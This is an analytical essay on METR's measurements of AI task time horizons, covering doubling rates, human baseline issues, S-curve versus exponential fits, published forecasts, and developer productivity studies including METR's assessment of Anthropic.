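METR's next update (Kinniment et al., November 2026) added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

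The length of tasks that models can complete rose from 59 minutes in February 2025 to about 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That is a little over five doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached only six and a half hours. The new tasks could account for some of this sixfold gap, but the January revision changed no model's estimate by nearly that much. Progress on tasks of this kind has very probably sped up since Kwa and colleagues first measured it.

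### Whose working time?

The length of a task depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some software problems from METR's own code that METR's staff had already dealt with at work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times, but worse than one would expect from the staff's.

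METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. If METR had timed the experienced staff instead, horizons on this kind of work would be 5 to 18 times shorter. With a doubling time of seven months, the models would reach any given task length 16 to 29 months later.

The doubling time wouldn't change if the same factor applied to tasks of every length, because multiplying all the horizons by a constant moves the line on METR's chart up or down without changing its slope. The growth rate is therefore more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by including the uncertainty in human times, which METR's analysis treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the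 timed people were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from each other, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks in the first paper succeeded. The people who failed might have needed much more time, so the recorded times are probably shorter than a typical professional would take. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

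The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the measured growth rate too low. Suppose those people work twice as fast as the people who did the one-minute tasks. A task recorded as eight hours would then take the others 16. Going from one minute to eight hours takes about nine doublings, but going from one minute to 16 hours takes about ten, so the real doubling time would be about 10 percent shorter than the measured one. The bias would have to be much larger to turn a seven-month doubling time into a four-month one.

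### How small errors limit long tasks

If a model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, because 0.99^69 is about a half. At 99.9 percent it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, and at 99.99 percent about 6,931. The first improvement adds 0.9 percentage points of accuracy and the second adds 0.09, but each makes the tasks the model can complete half the time about ten times as long.

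Someone who tested only single steps would therefore see progress almost stop just as the model became able to do a day's work instead of an hour's. The speech-recognition record showed the same contrast between accuracy and words per error.

The arithmetic alone doesn't make the time horizon grow exponentially. If the error rate per step fell by equal amounts, from 1 percent to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the number of steps a model could complete with even odds would be 69, 86, 115, 173 and 346. The horizon would grow by a factor of 1.25 at first and 2 at the end, and the next equal reduction would make it infinite. For the horizon to double at regular intervals, the error rate has to halve at regular intervals, which depends on how the models improve and isn't guaranteed by the definition of the time horizon.

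Toby Ord has suggested a version of this model in which a system has the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the half-life h. The chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so h is also the 50 percent horizon. The table compares this model with METR's S-curve for a system with a one-hour horizon, using the steepness found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

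| Task length | Half-life model | METR's S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 16 hours | under 0.01% | 6% |

For short tasks, an exponential decay and METR's S-curve are hard to tell apart. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which compared people and models on a website's mathematical programming problems, found that the two curves gave similar rankings of models and similar horizons. It adds that METR's curve is a convenient description and doesn't explain why models fail.

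METR's own results don't fit the simplest half-life model very well. Under that model, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but METR found about a fifth. The consistency of repeated attempts is stronger evidence against the model. If GPT-5 had an independent 50 percent chance on every attempt at a task near its horizon, six attempts would all have the same outcome only 3 percent of the time. Instead, it always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of such tasks. In a reanalysis of METR's data, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that 83 percent of sets of repeated attempts had a single outcome, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent given the task's length.

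So random slips can't explain all the failures. Among tasks of the same length, only some contain a step that a particular model nearly always gets wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also explain why the success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than a single half-life implies.

Mistakes don't always ruin a task, because a model can sometimes correct them. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. This happened in only two of 32 failures by o1. If a model learns to notice and fix nine out of ten of its errors, it can do tasks ten times as long without getting any single step right more often. Part of the growth in horizons may come from this ability, which tests of single steps don't measure.

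### Equal steps in score, doublings in hours

On METR's tasks, a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points in its overall score. A chart of the scores therefore looks much like METR's chart of time horizons on a logarithmic axis, with a fairly straight line that becomes steeper around 2024.

The number 6 comes almost entirely from how the task lengths are spread. They range from one second to about 30 hours, or 108,000 seconds, which is nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across these doublings, each doubling would contain about 6 percent of them. A model that doubled its horizon would then gain about 6 points, however steep its success curve.

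Critics can fairly say that linear progress on the test becomes exponential when METR converts scores to hours. But the linear trend in scores depends on an arbitrary choice of tasks, unlike the time horizons in hours. If the designers had used 30 tasks that take humans 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 30 hours, models that could do every task up to 4, 8 and 16 hours would score 13, 27 and 53 percent. The score would then double each time, while the horizons would be the same as on the original tasks. If the question is how fast the length of feasible tasks has grown, "exponentially" is a better answer than "linearly".

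It is harder to say whether a task twice as long requires twice the capability. METR puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one update to an existing model, which added 426 minutes, would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

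That sounds absurd, though the example is less decisive than it appears. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that the real increase could have been as small as 25 minutes. At 80 percent reliability, the update added only about 40 percent as much as all earlier progress. Still, in any series that doubles, each doubling adds as much as all the previous ones combined, so anyone who treats hours as units of capability has to accept such comparisons regularly.

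The alternative is to measure capability by the logarithm of the horizon, and research on people gives some support for this. A common psychological model of how long people take to solve problems treats difficulty and ability as multipliers. A slightly harder problem takes everyone, say, 20 percent longer, and a slightly more able person finishes everything 20 percent sooner. Equal steps in difficulty then multiply the time by equal factors. The same would apply to METR's staff, who were 5 to 18 times as fast as its contractors, though few people would call them 18 times as capable.

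If this model is right, a machine that gains the same amount of ability each year will have a time horizon that grows exponentially. The doubling would come from how human working time increases with difficulty. The hours still matter, because an employer who pays by the hour may care much more about 426 extra minutes than about equal steps on an ability scale.

### A flat stretch from two minutes to half an hour

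METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how hard each task was for AI from which systems had solved it, then using a flexible curve, called a spline, to model how difficulty rose with human time.

Difficulty for AI rose fairly steadily with task length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose, so a 20-minute task was not much harder than a three-minute one. A system can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

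To check that the new curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and used four to predict the results on the fifth. Their predictions were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 period. The two methods gave nearly the same success curves for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch affects the history of the trend more than it affects estimates of recent models.

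Their model also estimates each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. Oddly, when they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than the researchers' own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore mainly record ability on its tasks, with minutes as labels on the axis. The labels are about right on average but misleading in the flat stretch.

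The relationship between task length and difficulty could change again for longer tasks. If a month-long project were only slightly harder for AI than a week-long one, a small improvement in the models could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rose steeply with length, the horizon could stall while the models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth so far, but they see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours will follow the same pattern.

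Fitting one curve to very different tasks also has the strange result that a model's estimated horizon can fall when its record improves. If we pretend that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about a quarter. This happens because failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve, so that it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Small differences between the horizons of two strong models therefore deserve little weight.

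### Clean tasks and messy ones

Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Real work often involves vague goals, other people and mistakes that can't be undone. A 40-hour horizon on tasks like METR's might therefore correspond to a much shorter one on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show such a gap.

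To measure the effect, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make tasks messy, such as a limited resource, a novel situation or the need to coordinate in real time, and counted how many each task had. For tasks of a given length, each additional feature lowered success by roughly 8 percent. But models improved just as quickly on the messier tasks. Between the start of 2023 and early 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half.

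This is a good but limited reply to the claim that progress occurs only on clean tasks. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Their evidence that the trend is similar therefore comes from tasks much less messy than a research project.

Automatic scoring can check whether code passes its tests, but a colleague would also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. In later work, METR found that AI systems score substantially lower when people judge the result as a whole. METR also accepts that its tasks are "much 'cleaner'" than most valuable work.

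A company may not want software that fails half the time. METR replies that horizons at 50 and 80 percent reliability have grown at similar rates, so it expects a similar trend at higher levels. But even with similar growth rates, the horizons differ greatly in length. In the half-life model, the 99 percent horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50 percent horizon, so a system with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours could do tasks of about 35 minutes with 99 percent reliability. Measuring the 99 percent horizon directly would require a great many short tasks with almost no faults, because a few broken tasks could account for most of the failures.

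### Software and other kinds of work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, objects that AI companies concentrate their training on these subjects. They have their own reasons for doing so, apart from doing well on METR's chart, so progress elsewhere may be slower. The post also notes that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR has since added tasks, which helps with the small sample but not with the narrow range of subjects.

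As a check, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to somebody else's tasks, the real software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, and again found exponential growth. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that 70 is too short, because the people who labeled the repairs underestimated how long the easiest ones would take. These low estimates shorten the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which makes the growth look faster.

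METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, but the horizons themselves differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The same model might be able to do a day's work in one field but only a few minutes' work in another. If horizons in two fields were a hundred times apart and both doubled every seven months, the field with the shorter horizon would be almost four years behind.

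In some fields the time horizon may not be a useful measure, because the method depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that Kwa and Cheng of METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time was also a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Watching an hour of video to find one fact takes a person an hour, but it need not require more skill than finding a fact in a one-minute clip. When a task's length is only weakly related to its difficulty, researchers can still fit a curve and calculate a 50 percent horizon, but a longer horizon doesn't show much about what the model can do.

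The November 2026 update included tasks for which success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks matter for forecasts because AI research involves choosing what to test and judging whether an argument works. They are also hard to use for reinforcement learning, so a week-long horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of how soon models will do them well.

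## Whether the data can tell an exponential from an S-curve

People who accept METR's time horizon as a measure of capability can still disagree about where it is heading, because the measurements so far could fit an exponential, the lower part of an S-curve, or growth that is faster than either.

### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

If exponential growth would take a quantity to x, the matching S-curve with a ceiling of K takes it to x / (1 + x/K). While x is small compared with K, the two are almost equal. The table compares a time horizon that starts at one minute and doubles at regular intervals with S-curves that have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 minutes (about 17 and 167 hours).

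| Doublings | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

After eight doublings the lower S-curve is only 20 percent below the exponential, and the uncertainty in time horizons is much larger than that gap. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and *How to game the METR plot* gives the 95 percent interval as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

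The ceiling is even harder to estimate. Suppose researchers know that the exponential would have reached 256 minutes by now. If they measure 250, the implied ceiling is about 10,700 minutes. If they measure 230, which is 8 percent lower, the implied ceiling falls almost fivefold, to about 2,300. If they measure 256 or more, the data imply no ceiling.

One reason METR gives for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data is that, before the curve bends, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes". METR also calls the logistic curve a poor fit because growth shows no sign of slowing. That goes too far, because an S-curve with a high enough ceiling fits exponential data as well as an exponential does. The data then leave the height of the ceiling undetermined.

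An S-curve's inflection point is much more informative, because the value there is exactly half the ceiling and the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its starting value. Anyone who can locate that point can calculate where growth will stop.

### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI had already passed this point. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found an inflection on June 6, 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so their typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

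Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they acknowledged that continued exponential growth was also plausible. Their paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a less cautious title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

The comparison of errors favors the S-curve for reasons that have little to do with AI. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve that minimized this error, while METR had minimized the error in the logarithm of the time horizon. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. All 15 models were used for fitting, so none were left for a test. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair.

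Another of their results shows how unfair the comparison is. They also fitted a more flexible model made of exponentials, which includes METR's curve as a limiting case and so could have come arbitrarily close to that curve's error of 340. Its error was 2,875, because they fitted it to success rates on individual tasks instead of minimizing the error in horizons measured in minutes.

### Minutes or logarithms

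Suppose a curve is 20 percent too low for a model with a one-minute horizon and 20 percent too low for one with a 160-minute horizon. The errors are 0.2 and 32 minutes. Least-squares fitting squares them, so the second counts 25,600 times as much as the first. A curve fitted in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors count equally.

A rough reconstruction shows that the mean squared error can hide a large miss on a single model. An S-curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and its inflection on June 6, 2025, steep enough to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured 59 minutes, comes within about 11 minutes of GPT-5's result. But it gives GPT-4 a horizon of 11 seconds, when METR measured about four minutes. GPT-4 is one of the most important models in the series, yet missing its horizon by a factor of about 20 adds only about 1 to the mean squared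 error.

Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty grows with the horizon. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than 18 hours wide, so fitting the horizon in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain measurements. But a logarithmic fit gives GPT-2 as much influence as GPT-5 over a forecast for 2026, which is partly why a single line starting in 2019 was slow to reflect the faster growth since 2024.

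Whether a curve is slowing down also depends on the scale. An S-curve plotted in minutes gets steeper until its inflection point and then flattens, but on a logarithmic axis its slope falls from the start. METR's series got steeper on a logarithmic axis around 2024, so the S-curve that fits well in minutes has the wrong shape on that axis.

### The ceiling and the models that passed it

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons on either side of June 6, 2025, as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. Doubling them puts the ceiling of the fitted S-curve between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

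Claude Opus 4.5 was above that, at 4 hours 49 minutes. METR had published this estimate in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues did not include the model among their 15. The estimate doesn't settle the matter, because its interval extends well below three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence. METR added it on February 20, 2026, 11 days after the date on the preprint, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra reports that even the low end of its interval was 5.3 hours.

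In the meantime, a change of tasks had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 percent (METR, 2026). Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it between 4.8 and 5.7 hours, so the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 may no longer be above it. GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours in September, about seven times the top of that range.

The blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the Wharton team's forecast first place in a "hall of fame" of S-curves that people saw too early. The runners-up are energy forecasters who kept expecting solar installations to level off, and United Nations demographers who kept expecting falling birth rates to do so. These examples show that a premature ceiling is a common mistake. They can't show how common, because nobody has counted the cases where a forecaster expected a plateau and got one. (The storage on Brooks's iPods would be one.)

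The later measurements rule out a ceiling of about four hours, but they are consistent with many higher ones. At 40 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would be only 4 percent below the exponential it initially follows.

### S-curves stacked on each other

Ge and colleagues had a second model, which is more interesting than the first. It splits a model's ability into a base part B, from training on more data with more parameters, and a reasoning part R, from teaching models to reason at length:

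time horizon = c₁ × B × (1 + c₂ × R).

Base ability B and reasoning ability R each follow an S-curve over time, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and R counts only for models trained to reason. The parts multiply because reasoning builds on what the base model can already do. In the fit, base ability passes its inflection point on November 21, 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning ability reaches its own on June 6, 2026. On this account, base progress was flattening when reasoning models arrived, and reasoning kept total capability rising.

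Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of k evenly spaced S-curves at first grows as e^(kx), where x is time, because all k curves are growing at their full rate. The product's growth rate then drops by one each time a curve levels off, and the product is nearly flat after the last inflection. With three curves, the rate goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0.

In this simplified version the percentage growth rate can only fall, but the measured rate rose in 2024. The fitted model can produce a rise because it adds reasoning partway through, as an extra factor that starts near 1. So the theorem supports the general idea that several S-curves can look like sustained growth, but its curve doesn't match METR's measurements.

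The fitted model's projections were close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then leveled off. The predicted plateau had not appeared by September, when the longest horizon was about six times what even METR's original seven-month trend implied.

Adding a third or fourth S-curve could explain later changes in the trend. If a new technique arrived every year and each eventually multiplied the time horizon by ten, the total would rise about tenfold a year for as long as new techniques kept coming, and over many years the growth would look exponential. Kurzweil expected computer hardware to progress this way. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, airspeed records rose this way through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

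The dispute then depends on whether another technique will arrive in time. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes progress stops without a new breakthrough, and they think only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect one. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* largely agrees that the best forecasts come from understanding the process, as when an epidemiologist knows how many people are still susceptible.

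For people who don't understand the process, the post recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is s / (T + s). Counting from 2019, AI's trend was seven years old, which gives a 22 percent chance of ending within two years. But the result depends on the starting date. Counting from 2024, when the faster pace began, the trend was about two years old, which gives a 50 percent chance.

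### Four curves that fit equally well

The blog post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tested the alternatives more evenly. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together from METR's results, under four assumptions about the shape of ability over time. A straight line in ability here means that the time horizon grows exponentially. The table gives the average predicted dates for reaching horizons of one month and 125 years at 50 percent reliability.

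| Shape of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Leveling off | almost never | almost never |

The four models fitted the existing results about equally well. A METR researcher objected in the comments that data going back to 2019 would favor the straight line or a slightly faster power law. The author refitted all four with the older AI models included, and still none fitted clearly better than the rest. In a fifth model, the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. This model was even less informative, because the data barely moved that date from the one implied by the author's starting assumptions.

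Epoch AI compared growth curves and found more evidence against a single straight line, but it couldn't choose among the faster alternatives either.

### The case for super-exponential growth

Super-exponential growth is just as hard to recognize early. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first three doublings take 10.8 months instead of 12, a difference nobody could detect with measurements as noisy as METR's. But the whole infinite series of doublings takes only 40 months, so the horizon would be infinite by then. With constant four-month doublings, it would have grown about a thousandfold in the same time.

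There are two main arguments for expecting this. One is that long tasks may stop getting harder. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that people who can do projects lasting a few months already have the skills for projects lasting years. He expects this to matter mostly after AI systems reach month-long tasks. Cotra makes the related argument that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a team can usually split a month of software development into smaller jobs. AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour jobs might manage projects of almost any size, though she doubts this will work completely because dividing up the project is also hard.

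If so, the time horizon could rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra mentions a colleague's proposal to measure tasks by how long a large team needs for them, which would reduce the measured length of projects that divide easily. Growth that is super-exponential in one worker's hours could be much slower in team time. Changing the measure can also make growth look faster. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures models against human reliability instead of a fixed 50 percent success rate, and finds a steeper rise and stronger support for a super-exponential curve.

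The other argument relies on feedback, as in Kurzweil's model of hardware. If AI speeds up AI research, better systems arrive sooner and speed it up further. The best-known forecast based on this idea is AI 2027, a scenario introduced in AI Futures Project's *Our first project*. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, follows later that year.

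The scenario's early forecasts were too high. Its super-exponential line reached four hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2025, as a reply to tdo pointed out, but GPT-5 reached 25 minutes at that reliability in August. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 passed four hours, but only at 50 percent reliability. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecasters' previous model had. About three months after that, AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, and Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

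Another revision came in November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The update defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

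Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes it as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a pace five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

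They then made several forecasts. Extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, predicted a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Fitting an exponential to employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027.

The agreement among these dates is less reassuring than it looks because the methods rely heavily on recent data from one company. The February date is the weakest. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4 percent chance in the model. This suggests that something in the model is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish what, so keeping only the few runs that match doesn't fix it.

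The underlying evidence is also hard to check. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One doubling of the pace is compatible with exponential growth that has switched to a shorter doubling time, since super-exponential growth requires the pace to keep rising.

### The case for a temporary burst

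The opposite view is that the fast growth since 2024 came from a one-time change and will fade. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that the year's progress could be a single jump from o3, followed by progress closer to the historical rate.

Reinforcement learning could cause a temporary speed-up. If a developer spends 1 percent as much compute on it as on pretraining, and increases that amount tenfold every year, the two will be equal after two years and total compute will have less than doubled. Another tenfold increase would then multiply the total by more than five. If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, then went back to doubling every seven months, they would end up about 11 times as long as if they had never sped up. On a logarithmic chart, the burst would appear as a steep stretch between two parallel lines.

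Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, weighs similar explanations for a further speed-up in 2026. One is a jump in model size that might not happen again. Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Alternatively, AI might be learning general skills that carry over to all long tasks, or helping Anthropic's researchers so much that they make progress three times as fast. Todd found these last two explanations less plausible but couldn't rule them out. METR's later assessment makes the effect on researchers more credible.

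The flat stretch that Fithian reports between 2 and 30 minutes could also produce a burst, because steadily improving models would cross it unusually fast. The best models had passed it by February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes, so the flat stretch can explain some of the speed-up in 2023 and 2024 but not the growth since.

The burst hasn't ended so far. In September 2026, the length of tasks that the best models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months. The mechanism could still be right, because developers can postpone the slowdown by raising total spending. But each further year at this pace makes it less likely that the burst is a one-time event.

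### Forecasts with dates on them

Because many curves fit the past data, forecasts are a better test. The table compares some of them with later measurements. Greenblatt predicted a doubling every 170 days. The figure for September 2026 applies that rate to GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted horizon | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 2025 | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025 |
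| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | August 2025 | about 12 hours in September 2026 | about 40 hours |
| Ge and colleagues, single S-curve | February 2026 | never above about 4 hours | about 12 hours that month |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by September |
| Cotra, revised | March 2026 | over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | not yet known |

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Early in 2025, Greenblatt thought that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by that August, more than three times what GPT-5 achieved. He lowered his expectations, and a year later the measured horizon was more than three times his new trend. His estimate of the probability of fully automated AI research by about the end of 2028 fell from 25 to 15 percent, then rose to just under 30, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify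 SWE tasks*. AI Futures also moved its forecast later, then earlier.

Cotra's January forecast was the most carefully hedged. The trend from 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 in case growth had sped up. Her 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours, so the September figure is already at its upper edge. She abandoned the forecast after seven weeks because Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and ten months of the year remained.

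Her revised forecast is harder to test. A horizon of 40 hours in September that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 80 hours by the end of December. A result above 100 hours would be evidence of further acceleration only if METR could measure such a horizon to within about 25 percent, far more precisely than it measured Opus 4.6.

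## What real-world effects show about the pace

Money and working time have units and true zeros, and people care about them directly, as they rarely do about benchmark scores. If AI is improving as fast as the time horizons suggest, its effects on paid work should be growing too, and we can measure those effects without a theory of intelligence.

But these effects depend on much more than what an AI system can do. Suppose an engineer's project takes ten hours: six to write the code, and four for meetings and waiting for colleagues to approve it. If an AI system makes the writing twice as fast, the project takes seven hours. If the writing is ten times as fast, the project takes 4.6 hours, and at a hundred times as fast, it takes just over four. However fast the writing gets, the project can't go more than 2.5 times as fast unless the meetings and approvals speed up too.

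Effects can also jump while capability rises steadily, as when a hospital can't use translated leaflets until nearly every sentence is right. Inferring the growth of capability from the growth of its effects therefore requires a model of everything in between, including prices, rules, competitors and colleagues.

### Developers who were slower with AI

In a trial published in 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterward, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

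This is consistent with the rise in time horizons. METR's staff finished tasks in their own code 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors did, so a task that would take a newcomer an hour may take an expert only a few minutes. An AI system that can do the newcomer's hour of work might still be no help to the expert.

One trial measures the effect of AI at only one time, and METR had difficulty getting a second measurement. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, concludes that more recent models do speed developers up but that the trial's design has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Others ran several agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at the same time, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

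Leaving out these tasks can make the measured saving much too small. If a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and doesn't affect the rest, it saves 25 percent of the developer's time. But if the developer withholds four-fifths of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial will measure a saving of only about 8 percent. METR therefore has good reason to think that the true speed-up was larger than in the raw data, but it can't say how much larger. The effect probably changed from a slowdown to a speed-up within about a year, but these trials can't show how fast it has grown.

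### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Studying a whole company avoids the problem of timing single tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers at Anthropic for 11 weeks, until the end of October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their conclusion that the pace of progress had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks.

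The main published measurement behind this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). This comparison needs only an interval scale, but the index's problems with spacing and changing tests still affect it. METR studied a company at work, but its public case rests mainly on a benchmark trend.

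The result also depends on how one analyzes the scores. Other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

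Anthropic's stated aim for the redactions, quoted by METR, was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9 figure but not most of the evidence METR found more persuasive.

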